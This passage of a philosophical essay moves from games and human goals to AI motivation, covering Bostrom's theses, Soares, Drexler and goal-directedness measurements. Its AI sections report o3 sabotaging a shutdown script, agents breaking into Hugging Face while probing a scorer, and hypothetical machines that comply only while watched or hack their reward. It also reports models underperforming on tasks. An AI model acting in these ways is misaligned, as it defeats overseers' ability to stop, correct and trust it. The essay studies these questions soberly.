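The scheme also creates new ways to fail. The robot has to decide which desire to pursue when several compete, as the robot with the five motivations did by multiplying weights. Its desire may also not match the purpose. If it learns that its user wants fruit in containers but not that the fruit should be sorted, it may become very good at putting it all in one bowl.

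## A player who takes up a goal for the sake of the struggle

The pupils at Hebb's school preferred arithmetic to the playground, but their teachers had set the sums. People who play games often make the problem for themselves. A golfer who has no use for a ball in a hole will spend four hours trying to get one into 18 holes in turn, using clubs even though her hands would do the job better. Usually a person has a problem because she already has a goal, as the woman on the doorstep did, but the golfer took up her goal because she wanted a problem.

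### Golf, mountains and unnecessary obstacles

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits argued that people play a game when they take on a goal and unnecessary restrictions for the sake of the activity that results. He called the goal pre-lusory (*ludus* is Latin for "game"), meaning that one can describe it without mentioning how the game allows players to reach it. In golf, this goal is for the ball to be in the hole. The rules forbid efficient ways of getting it there and leave only less efficient ones. Suits also required a lusory attitude, in which players accept the rules because the rules make the activity possible.

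A golfer who only wanted her ball in a hole 400 yards away could walk over and drop it in. She would know every step, so she would have a task but not a problem. Once she accepts that she may move the ball only by hitting it with a club, she no longer knows how to get it there, or at least not in four strokes. The rules turn the task into a problem without changing where the ball has to end up.

Mountaineers restrict themselves in a similar way, usually without a rule book. Imagine two people climbing a mountain roped together. One is an engineer who has to repair a radio mast at the summit and is climbing because her helicopter broke down. The other is climbing for fun and would have refused a seat in the helicopter. They make the same moves, but on Suits's definition the engineer isn't playing a game, because she would take an easier way up if she could find one.

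Suits included the player's attitude in his definition because he thought the behaviour needed explaining. He points out that people consider it irrational to add needless obstacles to anything except a game (quoted in The Marginalian, 2026). He was in effect asking what motivates the player. The pre-lusory goal can't be the whole motive, since a golfer's end, he remarks, is to get the ball into the hole in prescribed ways (quoted in Theopolis Institute's *Rule-Governed Games*, 2014).

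He also described the cheat, who pursues the goal without accepting the rules, and the trifler, who follows the rules without pursuing the goal. A trifler at chess might make only legal moves but just be trying to get his pieces to the far side of the board. Neither has the player's problem, which requires both the goal and the rules.

### Wanting to win for the sake of trying

A person with the lusory attitude can care a great deal about winning, or hardly at all. Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, distinguishes two types of play on this basis. In achievement play, a person wants to win, either for its own sake or for what winning brings, such as money for a professional poker player. In striving play, a person takes on a wish to win for the sake of the struggle. The struggle may be a means to something else, so someone who runs marathons for her health and doesn't mind where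 she finishes is also a striving player.

(Nguyen thinks that Suits was wrong to offer his definition as a complete account of games, since some storytelling games have no obstacles. He keeps it as a description of one kind of play.)

Nguyen describes friends opening a new board game. They sort the green, blue and gold tokens into piles without caring about any of them, and if they lost the blue ones, they could use pennies instead. Then they read that whoever collects the most green tokens wins. Half an hour later, someone is intently planning how to steal another player's pile. When the game ends, they sweep all the tokens into a plastic bag. Nguyen calls goals like this disposable ends.

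A player who grabs a pile of tokens during the game can explain that he wants to win. If someone asks why he wants to win, he can say that trying to win makes for a good evening. The good evening comes from the trying, so winning isn't a means to it. If his friends handed him all the green tokens, he would win, but the game would be spoiled. To have a good evening, he needs to want the tokens and have trouble getting them.

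Before play, the players adopt the goal because it sets a good problem. Once they have adopted it, the order of explanation reverses, and the goal explains what they do about the problem.

This works only if the players more or less forget why they adopted the goal. A friend of Nguyen's was losing badly at Monopoly to his ten-year-old son. The boy was enjoying himself so much that whenever his father was about to go bankrupt, the boy gave him some cash and started bankrupting him again. If players kept in mind that they were playing for the struggle, they would have reason to do the same, and an adult winning an untimed chess game would have reason to put off checkmate. Nguyen thinks such players would never become absorbed in a game, because they would have to worry about winning too soon as well as about losing. Players must therefore treat winning as a final goal while they play. Nguyen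 compares this to Henry Sidgwick's "paradox of hedonism", that people get pleasure by pursuing something else.

The larger purpose doesn't disappear altogether. Players still sometimes notice whether they are having fun, and they stop for a fire alarm or a text from a friend in distress. Nguyen describes this as a temporary agent nested inside the whole person. The temporary agent chooses the moves, and the whole person decides whether to keep playing.

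He may exaggerate how completely players must forget. He accepts that parents and chess tutors choose some moves for the other player's benefit, and many adults ease off against a weaker friend without losing interest in the game. But someone who thought only about the friend's enjoyment would be entertaining the friend rather than playing.

### One motive or two

Nguyen offers his own racquetball games as one piece of evidence that striving play exists. He and his wife play for health and enjoyment, and he tries hard to win. Suppose they are evenly matched and a professional offers free lessons to him alone. He thinks he could reasonably refuse, because the lessons would make the games lopsided. If winning were his ultimate goal, he says, he should accept them.

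The weak point in this argument is that a player might want to win only when winning is hard. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whom Nguyen discusses, holds that the value of games lies in difficult achievement. On that view, a win over an outclassed opponent is worth little, so a player who cares only about worthwhile wins might also refuse the lessons. He would still want those wins for their own sake. Other cases better distinguish him from a player who takes up the goal for the sake of the struggle.

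| | Wants any win | Wants a hard-earned win | Wants the struggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the free lessons | Yes | Perhaps not | No |
| Is content if the opponent forfeits | Yes | No | No |
| Is content after losing a close match | No | No | Yes |

Only the last row distinguishes the player who wants the struggle from the one who wants a hard-earned win. Many people do say after losing that they had a wonderful game, although some say so only to be polite.

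A better example is what Nguyen calls stupid games, which are fun only if people try to win and are most fun when they fail. In one, everybody puts a paper bag over their head and stumbles about, trying to pull off other people's bags. The winner is the last person with a bag on, and the best part is watching how long she takes to realise that she has won. Probably no one plays this for the achievement, but the failures are funny only because people are really trying to win.

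If striving play exists, the player seems to have two motives, because wanting to win and wanting a struggle can call for different moves. A player who can checkmate has reason to do so if she wants to win, but reason to make almost any other move if she wants a struggle. The boy at Monopoly acted on his wish for a struggle, whereas most adults would play the checkmate.

The two motives are still closely connected. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that philosophers often confuse whether we value something as an end with whether its value depends on a condition. Something can be an end for us and still be valuable only under certain conditions, and winning at charades fits this description. Nguyen imagines a host who proposes the game to help shy guests mingle and gives it up when they start bickering. Winning then seems pointless to the host, rather than a prize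 sacrificed for the sake of peace, because its value depended on the game being worth playing.

A desire adopted in this way may not be genuine. Elijah Millgram argued in *Practical Induction* (1997) that people can't acquire a genuine desire just because it would be useful to have it. Suppose a car salesman takes a pill that makes him want a moonroof, so that he can sell moonroofs with enthusiasm. Later he loses his job, and his employer offers him a discount on a car with all the extras. Millgram thinks that the salesman won't pay for the moonroof, because he will remember why he came to want one, and that his unwillingness to act on the desire shows it wasn't genuine.

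Nguyen replies that the salesman only needed to have the desire, but a player needs to act on it, because there is no struggle unless he tries to win. The player's reason for acquiring the desire is therefore also a reason to act on it. This reply works for most of the game but is less convincing at the last move, when winning ends the struggle that gave the player his reason. Nguyen could answer that nobody wanted a struggle that one side keeps prolonging.

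The objection that I-want-to-win is only a new form of an old wish seems stronger. The philosopher Schmidtz (2008) lists being good at what we do among the goals that people find themselves with. If a player already wishes to do well at whatever she is doing, the rules of a board game only have to specify what counts as doing well. This would explain how she comes to care about green tokens within minutes, and why she stops caring when the game ends. It would also explain why people dragged into a game by relatives often end up caring who wins, although they had no wish for a struggle.

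Nguyen considers a similar suggestion, that players only shut out their other goals and acquire no new ones, and he answers it with the stupid games and the charades. But a standing wish to do well could motivate the player in both examples. If it does, the tokens give her something to aim for, but her motivation comes from a wish she had before the game. She would still have two separate motives, to do well and to have a good evening, but she would have adopted only the target.

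### Goals that are useful to have

Some readers complain that Nguyen's account covers too much. *In Defense of Wasting Time*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, objects that he finds striving throughout life, which makes it unclear why he should confine it to games. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp notes that people regularly take up knitting, kickboxing or cooking for the sake of health or company. If they are right, people often adopt goals for the sake of the activity, and some of these goals last much longer than an evening.

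Harry Frankfurt claims more generally, in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992), that final goals are useful as well as valuable for themselves. The blogger MacIver (2025) sums up the idea as taking on final ends for instrumental purposes, to avoid being bored. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a person can do a great deal of good just by pressing a button. Frankfurt thinks a life devoted to pressing it would be less meaningful than one devoted to a smaller good that required complex and varied work. A final goal can therefore be worth having partly because it is hard to reach, as in golf.

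This is another way the regress of motives could end. A man may restore old clocks for no further reason, and part of the reason he has such a goal at all may be that he would otherwise have nothing to do. But he can't acquire a goal just because having it would be useful. If he is bored and a friend proves to him that caring about orchids would cure his boredom, the proof won't make him care about them.

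In a later lecture, *Some Mysteries of Love*, Frankfurt (2000) argues that our final goals come from what we love, and that we can't choose what to love. By love he means a concern for the good of a person, a country or an ideal for its own sake. He discusses a well-known example in which a man sees two people drowning, a stranger and his wife, and can save only one. Bernard Williams had said that a man who looked for a general principle permitting him to save his wife would have "one thought too many". Frankfurt goes further and says that a man who loves his wife needs no thoughts at all to jump in once he sees what is happening.

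In Frankfurt's example, a man's love for a woman makes her danger a problem for him and also moves him to deal with it. This is about as clear a human case as there is of a single state both creating a problem and motivating its solution. It isn't circular, because he doesn't love her in order to have someone to rescue. Nguyen's player, by contrast, wants the tokens in order to have the struggle of getting them.

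Frankfurt doesn't think that love needs a justification, and he holds that his children are precious to him because he loves them, rather than the other way round. He does suggest that love has causes. For example, people are attached to being alive, presumably because of natural selection. His account ends the regress where Hume and Nagel ended it, at a desire that has a cause but no motive. This leaves little room for a person who has no strong attachment yet and wants to find one.

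### Choosing surgery and then loving it

*Choosing Ends* uses such a person as its main example. Schmidtz imagines a teenager called Kate who has no idea what to do with her life but wants to do something. She decides to become a surgeon and in time pursues surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier goal of settling on a career a maieutic end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by acquiring another goal.

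Schmidtz argues that surgery need not be only a means to having a career, because Kate's reason for choosing a goal can differ from her reason for pursuing it. If she had wanted only prestige, she would have lost her reason to operate when she stopped caring about prestige. Her teenage goal of having a career is different, because she achieved it when she settled on surgery. She may still value having a career, but she no longer has to pursue it. Schmidtz compares it to his car, which he always values but has to chase only when the brake fails on a hill.

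Kate may also have a broader goal of finding things to live for, which remains after she has found one, so perhaps she loves her husband only as a means to it. Schmidtz replies with a case in which the husband dies in a car accident. If her devotion was only a means, it no longer serves its purpose and she should transfer it to somebody else, but she can't. The case resembles the neighbour opening the front door, except that Kate's devotion survives the loss of its supposed purpose, whereas a golfer's wish to win usually ends soon after the round. This suggests that her devotion had become a final goal.

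Schmidtz notes that Kate's need for something to live for pushes her to choose but does not guide her choices as surgery later does. In Hebb's terms, it is an engine without a steering gear. Any reason to prefer surgery to jazz guitar has to come from elsewhere, and Kate's is partly that her friends find her playing intolerable. If she has no reason to prefer either, Schmidtz thinks she can reasonably pick one and hope to grow into it.

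People who build model ships want a beautiful ship, but they would lose interest if it took only a moment to assemble. They want both the result and the work, much as Nguyen says he might play poker both for the money and for the struggle. Schmidtz thinks a challenge can also be too big, so coaching children's football might give a person more to live for than trying to end world hunger.

Schmidtz also tries to show that a person's goals can justify each other, leaving none unjustified. People start with an instinct to survive. Having things to live for helps them survive, so they have a reason to find some. Once they do, they need to survive to pursue them. He admits that this is circular but says the circle isn't vicious, because its links have empirical content. It might turn out, for instance, that people with careers and families are no keener to stay alive than anyone else. "She wants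 to get in because she wants to get in" could not turn out false in this way.

This seems sound as an account of how someone comes to have her goals. The instinct comes first, and the later goals give survival a further point. It is less convincing as a justification. Consider a man who works only to pay for his car and needs the car only to drive to work. Each link in the chain has a reason, but his life still looks pointless. Schmidtz says that once every link has a justification, there is nothing left to ask about the chain as a whole, but the man might well ask what the whole chain is for. Schmidtz could answer that the man has failed to find anything to live for. That is true, but it means that the quality of the goals matters as well as how they fit together.

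### Goals that come up along the way

The accounts so far describe a person who lacks a goal and then adopts one. John Dewey thought this often gets the order wrong, because people are usually doing something before they have a definite goal. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he remarks that people set up targets to make their throwing and shooting more effective and meaningful, rather than shooting because there are targets. He called such goals ends-in-view, meaning results that a person foresees during an activity and uses to direct the rest of it.

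A woman might start clearing a corner of her garden because she likes to be outdoors. She notices that water collects there and decides to make a pond. From then on, she chooses where to dig because of the pond, and she has new problems to solve, such as how to line the hole. If she hits a thick root, she may decide on a smaller pond. The pond wasn't her reason for starting to dig, and she didn't think it up to have something to dig.

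Suits's golfer, by contrast, knows where the ball has to go before she starts, and she can't move the hole when her ball lands in a bunker. But the first golfers were presumably hitting things with sticks before anyone settled on the hole as the goal, and Dewey's remark about targets describes that stage.

Dewey held that people are already active and don't need a motive to make them do something, so a goal only has to explain why their activity takes one course rather than another. This weakens the regress argument, which is tempting if we picture a person sitting idle until a goal supplies a motive. The goal of making a pond can grow out of the digging and then guide it without circularity, because it guides only the digging that comes afterward.

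Hebb once held much the same view, but he gave it up when well-fed students with nothing to see or hear couldn't keep their thoughts going. Dewey could reply that the students had been cut off from the surroundings that activity needs. He has more trouble explaining goals that don't grow out of what a person is already doing. If the woman's brother calls to say that their mother is in hospital, she will drop the spade and look for her car keys, and her gardening doesn't explain this new goal.

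## An assistant with a task and a machine with a final goal

When the woman drops her spade to look for her car keys, we learn that her mother matters more to her than the pond. We can learn just as much about an artificial agent from what it does when its task no longer serves a purpose.

Suppose two agents are each trying to get 200 chairs into a village hall by Saturday. One is an assistant, which is hiring the chairs because Priya asked it to, so that her wedding guests can sit down. The other is a machine whose final goal is to have 200 chairs in that hall on Saturday. At first, nobody can tell them apart. They have the same problem, and both try a second hire company when the first has no chairs left.

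| What happens on Wednesday | The assistant | The machine with the final goal |
|---|---|---|
| Priya cancels the job | Stops | Carries on |
| The wedding moves to a garden with benches | Stops, or asks Priya | Carries on |
| A cousin delivers 200 chairs to the hall | Stops | Stops |

The first two changes tell the agents apart, just as opening the front door showed what the woman wanted from the gravel. The cousin's delivery doesn't, though it would reveal an agent that was hiring chairs out of habit. The move to the garden also shows how an assistant understood its job, since one that took the request literally would keep hiring chairs until Priya told it to stop.

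Carrying on after a job is cancelled is better evidence about an agent's final goals than stopping is. A machine that expects Priya to switch it off if it disobeys might cancel the order while she is looking and place it again on Friday. A careful tester would therefore cancel the job when the agent has reason to think nobody will check. Even then, stopping shows only that the chairs aren't the agent's final goal. The assistant might have the final goal of doing what Priya wants, in which case her change of mind changes what that goal requires.

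Real assistants sometimes fail a version of this test. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down partway through a set of maths problems. It did so in 7 of 100 runs even when the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown, and much more often when they hadn't. o3 is unlikely to have valued the maths for its own sake. Training may have taught it to finish tasks and remove whatever prevents it from finishing them. Since telling o3 to allow the shutdown prevented most of the sabotage, uncertainty about what the user wanted probably explains much of it, but not the seven runs in which o3 disobeyed that instruction.

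### What Bostrom's two theses claim

An intelligent machine could care about chairs for their own sake, silly as that may seem, if Bostrom (2012) is right. His orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be very good at all three and still have only one final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a particular beach.

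Hume would say that a very intelligent machine could believe that counting sand is worthless and still keep counting, because a belief can't move it to do something better without a desire. Bostrom welcomes Hume's support but thinks the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might even work so differently from people that it has nothing like beliefs and desires. Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning around his preferences, for instance by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays.

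The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which goals machines will have. Bostrom notes that it might be hard to give a superintelligent machine the goal we want. He also remarks that motivations may need to be part of how an agent makes decisions for the agent to "have" them. If so, a file containing the words "200 chairs in the hall" isn't a final goal until the machine uses it to choose what to do.

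His second thesis, instrumental convergence, does predict behaviour. Some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The machine can't get its chairs to the hall on Saturday if somebody switches it off on Thursday, so it has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because if it starts wanting to deliver tables instead, the chairs won't arrive. Bostrom thinks this second reason is in a sense more fundamental for software, which can survive as a copy.

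He allows for exceptions. For example, an agent might give itself the final goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it enough to make deals with it. Frankfurt's bored man would have liked to acquire a final goal because having one would be useful, but seeing this wasn't enough to give him one. A program that can edit its own goals might not have this difficulty.

Omohundro (2008) had made similar predictions in "The Basic AI Drives". He expected almost all self-improving systems to protect their goals, and the parts that measure their success, from interference. He also expected them to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless somebody counteracts it, rather than something like hunger. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an urge. He points out that filling in a tax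 return helps people with most of their other goals, but we wouldn't normally say that they have a drive to do it.

An urge and a predicted subgoal can lead to different behaviour. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a robot that is fetching coffee. The robot has no fear of death, but it will try to avoid a truck because it can't deliver the coffee if the truck flattens it. If the coffee could arrive only if the robot were destroyed, it might sacrifice itself more readily than a person would, because it has no survival instinct pushing it the other way.

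The coffee robot is an assistant, so convergence isn't confined to machines with strange final goals. Priya's assistant also has a reason to stay switched on until Saturday, though it loses that reason when she cancels the job. Until then, it may find subgoals she would never have approved. During a security test, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

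### Häggström's challenges

The mathematician Olle Häggström examined both theses, and Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, probes them from four directions.

The first exception to the orthogonality thesis involves goals about the agent's own mind, which can't always be combined with high intelligence for long. Bostrom concedes that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might soon stop being intelligent. This exception doesn't affect most goals, including those about sand or chairs.

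The second comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who doubts that a goal can keep its meaning as a machine learns more about the world. He imagines a machine built to get as many souls as possible into heaven, which then discovers that there are no souls. It might have every reason to protect its goal without knowing what protecting it would involve. The chair machine's goal is less likely to lose its meaning, although the machine may have to decide whether borderline objects, such as beanbags, count as chairs.

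The third is moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. If such facts exist and anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them, a sufficiently intelligent machine might abandon its chairs for something worthier. Bostrom answers that a machine could be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty one needs to grasp moral facts. This answer protects the thesis by defining "intelligence" narrowly, which seems fair as long as nobody then uses the thesis to argue about wisdom.

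The last challenge comes from human motivation. People are the most intelligent agents we know, yet few of them could list their final goals, and they don't guard those goals very carefully. Bostrom himself observes that people often seem happy to let their values drift. *AI prediction case study 5* makes a similar point against Omohundro, who cites people's desire to improve themselves as evidence for his drives. Many people have no such desire, and some reject high-powered careers. They should count as evidence against the theory if ambitious people count as evidence for it. A defender has to assume either that superintelligent machines would have different motives from these people, or that these people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent.

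Häggström calls the criticisms "far from conclusive", and that seems right for the orthogonality thesis, because a claim about what is possible "in principle" is hard to refute. Instrumental convergence is more vulnerable, because something can increase an agent's chances of success without being worth the effort. For example, a machine that can hire 200 chairs with one telephone call has little reason to build a bunker to protect itself first.

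Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, uses decision theory to ask what rational agents would do if their desires were picked at random. He finds that they would still lean towards some kinds of choice, including ones that preserve their present desires, but he doesn't find support for everything on Bostrom's list. Other researchers have tried to prove that artificial agents are likely to seek power. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges.

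### Whether skill at long tasks brings wanting

Bostrom's theses concern agents that already have final goals. Language models didn't seem to have any, and by 2023 some people were asking when those who had predicted goal-driven machines would change their minds. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that AI systems were still bad at long tasks, such as novel large-scale engineering projects, and that this was "more-or-less the same fact" as their lack of wanting.

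On his definition, an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He made no claim about what goes on inside it. We don't usually say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. He wrote that imagining an AI succeeding at long tasks without more of this behaviour is imagining "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise".

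His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody can foresee.
2. A system that succeeds at them must therefore keep returning to its target after each obstacle.
3. Returning to a target in this way is wanting, in the behaviourist sense.
4. So a system that succeeds at long tasks wants something.
5. A person who tries to shut the system down is one more obstacle, and it will try to get round that person too.

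The first four steps are hard to dispute because they rest mostly on the definition, and Soares called his point almost tautological. The fifth doesn't follow from them. Priya's assistant might spend a week dealing with broken vans and double bookings and still stop the moment she cancels. On Soares's definition, it wanted the chairs to be in the hall for as long as Priya wanted them there. Once she cancels, it no longer has a target for her to obstruct.

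Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made a related objection in the comments. He noted that language-model agents already look for ways round obstacles when someone asks them to achieve X. If that is wanting, "you can control what it wants by giving it a different prompt". Arguments about the danger of AI depend on people being unable to do that, so he thought Soares was switching between two meanings of "want". One of Soares's defenders answered that whether people can see and control an AI's wants is a separate question and shouldn't be part of the definition. That is reasonable, but then showing that an AI wants something in this sense doesn't show whether people can see or control what it wants.

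Whether a chess program counts as wanting to win depends on which obstacles we consider. Soares treats such a program as a small example of wanting, because it reaches checkmate however its opponent moves. But a commenter pointed out that the program would do nothing to stop someone from flipping the board over, so its persistence is limited to obstacles within the game.

Soares made a second claim, "supported here by even less argument", that what an AI wants needn't be what people trained it to do or asked it for. The final step needs something like this claim. If Priya's assistant had really been pursuing completed projects, or the approval of a grader, her cancellation might get in its way. (Christiano himself thinks systems that earn high reward in many contexts are particularly likely to want reward.) But an assistant could be excellent at long jobs whether or not it has such a goal,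 so we can't tell from its skill alone.

Christiano also distinguished a system that wants X from one that is good at answering the question "Which action would produce the most X?" The second system may be just as good at answering that question about Y. Commenters replied by quoting Soares's argument that the world is too surprising for anyone to get a complete plan in advance, so the system has to keep running and reacting. Another commenter asked why a person couldn't just ask the question again at each step.

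He described an agent that works on a project for six months while a person rates each hour's actions by how well they seem to serve the project. The agent might learn to take steps that look good to the rater and never care about the outcome. It might also be worse at the job, since it would have no reason to take a step whose value the rater couldn't see. He admitted that nobody knew how large that disadvantage would be.

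A direct experiment would be to give many models jobs of different lengths, cancel them halfway, and see which models stop. If long tasks bring the kind of wanting that should worry people, the models that are best at long jobs should be the least likely to stop, even after allowing for differences in their training. If Christiano is right, whether a model stops should depend instead on its training and prompt.

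### Drexler's case for no wanting by default

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, argues that we base our expectations of AI on animals. Evolution selected whole organisms that stayed alive long enough to reproduce, so everything an animal can do exists because it served survival. Developers select a model's parameters for how well they reduce errors on training tasks, and the model's own survival isn't one of those tasks. Drexler compares the result with domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing. He says current systems have "responsive agency", meaning they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role.

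He also insists that the argument applies only to systems that "act on (not merely reason about) final goals", a condition that discussions of instrumental convergence often drop. This is a fair reading of Bostrom, whose thesis concerns what would help an agent achieve its goal. Being able to explain why the chair machine would resist being switched off doesn't give a model a reason to resist.

But an agent doesn't need an animal's drives to resist being stopped. The coffee robot avoids the truck because of its errand, and o3 sabotaged the shutdown script when only some maths problems were at stake. Drexler accepts that reinforcement learning, imitation of the people in the training data and commercial pressure can all produce goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour. He calls this contingent agency, because it depends on choices that people could make differently. His title is therefore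 stronger than his argument, which is about what happens by default. The default is no longer obvious now that developers routinely train models to complete long tasks.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, goes further and says that if nobody asks these systems anything, they will "just sit there impassively until the end of time". That is true of a language model on its own. A model with a timer or a loop can act without being asked, although most of the agents in the folders of public-service records did little when they were free to act.

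Drexler proposes dividing large projects among systems that don't need to want the result. One model might list hire companies for Priya, another might compare them, and a third might place the order she chooses. A follower of Soares could answer that the whole arrangement wants the chairs, since it finds another supplier when one drops out. That is true in Soares's sense of wanting. But Priya is part of the arrangement, and the models stop looking for chairs when she no longer wants them.

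### Being able to do a task and applying oneself to it

An agent can also accept a task, understand it and make only a moderate effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure this. They define goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. A poor result might come from a lack of skill, so they compare what a model does on a whole task with what its performance on the parts predicts:

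goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (predicted result − random result)

A score of 1 means the model used all the ability it had shown, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure any block any number of times, but each measurement was noisy, so it needed several for a good estimate. In a separate test, the researchers asked the model only for the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

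Suppose random towers average 15 cm. One model measures well enough to reach 17 cm, while another measures badly and could reach only 16. Both in fact average 16. The better measurer scores

(16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.5

and the worse one scores 1. Their towers are equally tall, but only the worse measurer did its best.

The other tasks were to work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers despite random errors and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia, and to do all this while also measuring the blocks. In the spring of 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on tasks with three to five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came so close that the researchers couldn't be sure these two fell short. The models ranked in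 roughly the same order on each task, which suggests that the measure reflects something fairly stable about them.

Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead anyway with a poor arrangement. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building specified towers but no better than the other models when it also had to plan them. Everitt and colleagues found that the drop wasn't accounted for by longer conversations, which can make models worse at many things.

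They also tried to motivate Gemini 2.0 Flash. It built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed far below the level expected from its measuring skill. This was one model on one task, but it suggests that asking for more effort isn't enough to draw out all the missing effort.

Gemini may have had a second goal, not mentioned in the prompt, that competed with building the tower. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. The method also assumes that models apply themselves fully to the small tests. If a model didn't, the method would underestimate its ability and therefore overestimate its dedication.

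Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, look inside the model for another way to separate the two. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal square. A wrong step could mean that the model wasn't pursuing the goal, or that it was mistaken about where things were. The researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong steps would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate.

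Those steps look like honest mistakes, but some would have matched the reconstructed map by chance, because there were only four possible moves. The map was also blurred, and overall the model's steps fitted the real grid better than they fitted the map. This is still a useful check on Everitt's approach, because that approach would make a model look as though it wasn't trying if it formed a false belief only during the larger task.

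### Machines that might stop trying

The models in the block tests cut corners on small jobs, but in MIT Technology Review's *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (2009), the neuroscientist Ed Boyden worries about a machine so intelligent that it gives up on large ones. He thinks Marvin, the robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* who has an enormous intellect and mostly sits around complaining, is just as plausible as the murderous computers of film. An advanced intelligence without the right motivation, he suggests, might calculate how long the sun has left, conclude that nothing lasts, and spend its time on video games.

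Boyden criticizes the idea of a singularity, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one. Repeating a step doesn't always lead to growth. If the step is "halve the number and add 1", 10 becomes 6, then 4, 3 and 2.5, getting ever closer to 2. Mathematicians call 2 a fixed point because applying the rule to it gives 2 again. Boyden fears that a society could settle at such a point, with everyone watching videos forever. To avoid this, designers would have to build machines that pass on both the ability and the desire to build further machines.

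This fits the orthogonality thesis in one respect. If intelligence doesn't come with a goal, a more intelligent machine won't necessarily want to build a successor. But the death of the sun is a poor reason for a machine to despair. The chair machine wants chairs in a hall on Saturday, long before the sun dies. Only an agent that wants its achievements to last would be discouraged by the sun's death, and Boyden hasn't shown why a machine should want that.

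His other argument, which doesn't depend on despair, is that something that merely simulates the satisfaction of a motive can hijack it, as drugs do in people with addictions and email does, more mildly, in many others. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach applies this to machines in his "Lebowski theorem", which states that no superintelligent system will bother with a task that is harder than hacking its own reward function. The name comes from the hero of *The Big Lebowski*, who would rather go bowling than take on a hard task. The theorem is a joke with a serious point, and Bach didn't offer a proof.

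Omohundro predicts the reverse, that almost all advanced systems will protect the parts that measure their success. Bach's theorem is plausible for a machine that judges its plans by the reward it expects, like the robot that could tape a photograph over its sensor. It is false for one that judges them by how many chairs will be in the hall, however intelligent it may be. (Which kind training tends to produce is the question about reward again.)

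Even a machine that wants reward might not relax. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives keeping a reward button pushed as one example of a final goal, and points out that factories would help with that too, by making walls, robots and weapons to guard the button. A machine that cared about next year's reward would have to protect the source of that reward until then, so it could relax only if it cared only about the present.

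### Subgoals that outlive their purpose

According to the same website, instrumental goals in a well-functioning mind "only stick around so long as they're useful". Bostrom likewise expects an agent to protect its final goals but change its subgoals whenever it learns something relevant. People don't manage this very well. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport described what he called the functional autonomy of motives. His examples include a miser who keeps adding to a useless pile of money and a former sailor who craves the sea. The sailor may first have gone to sea to earn a living, which he now does ashore. Allport thought that the old purpose explains how such a motive began but no longer sustains it.

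He also cited rats that kept scratching their ears after the irritation caused by an experimenter had healed. The sailor seems to be a different case. As far as we can tell, the rats only repeated a movement, but a sailor who moves inland may save for years to buy a boat, and a habit wouldn't lead him to find a new way back to the water.

An artificial agent could end up in the sailor's position because keeping track of reasons takes resources. Suppose Priya's assistant decides to keep an account open with the hire company and records the decision but not the reason. In November, after the wedding, it is still paying the monthly fee. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, designed a reasoning program called NARS on the assumption that an intelligent system never has enough time or knowledge. NARS derives new goals from old ones, but the derived goals then compete for its attention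 independently, so a derived goal can outlast the goal it came from. Sloman had noticed that the same thing can happen in agents that lose the record of what a subgoal was for.

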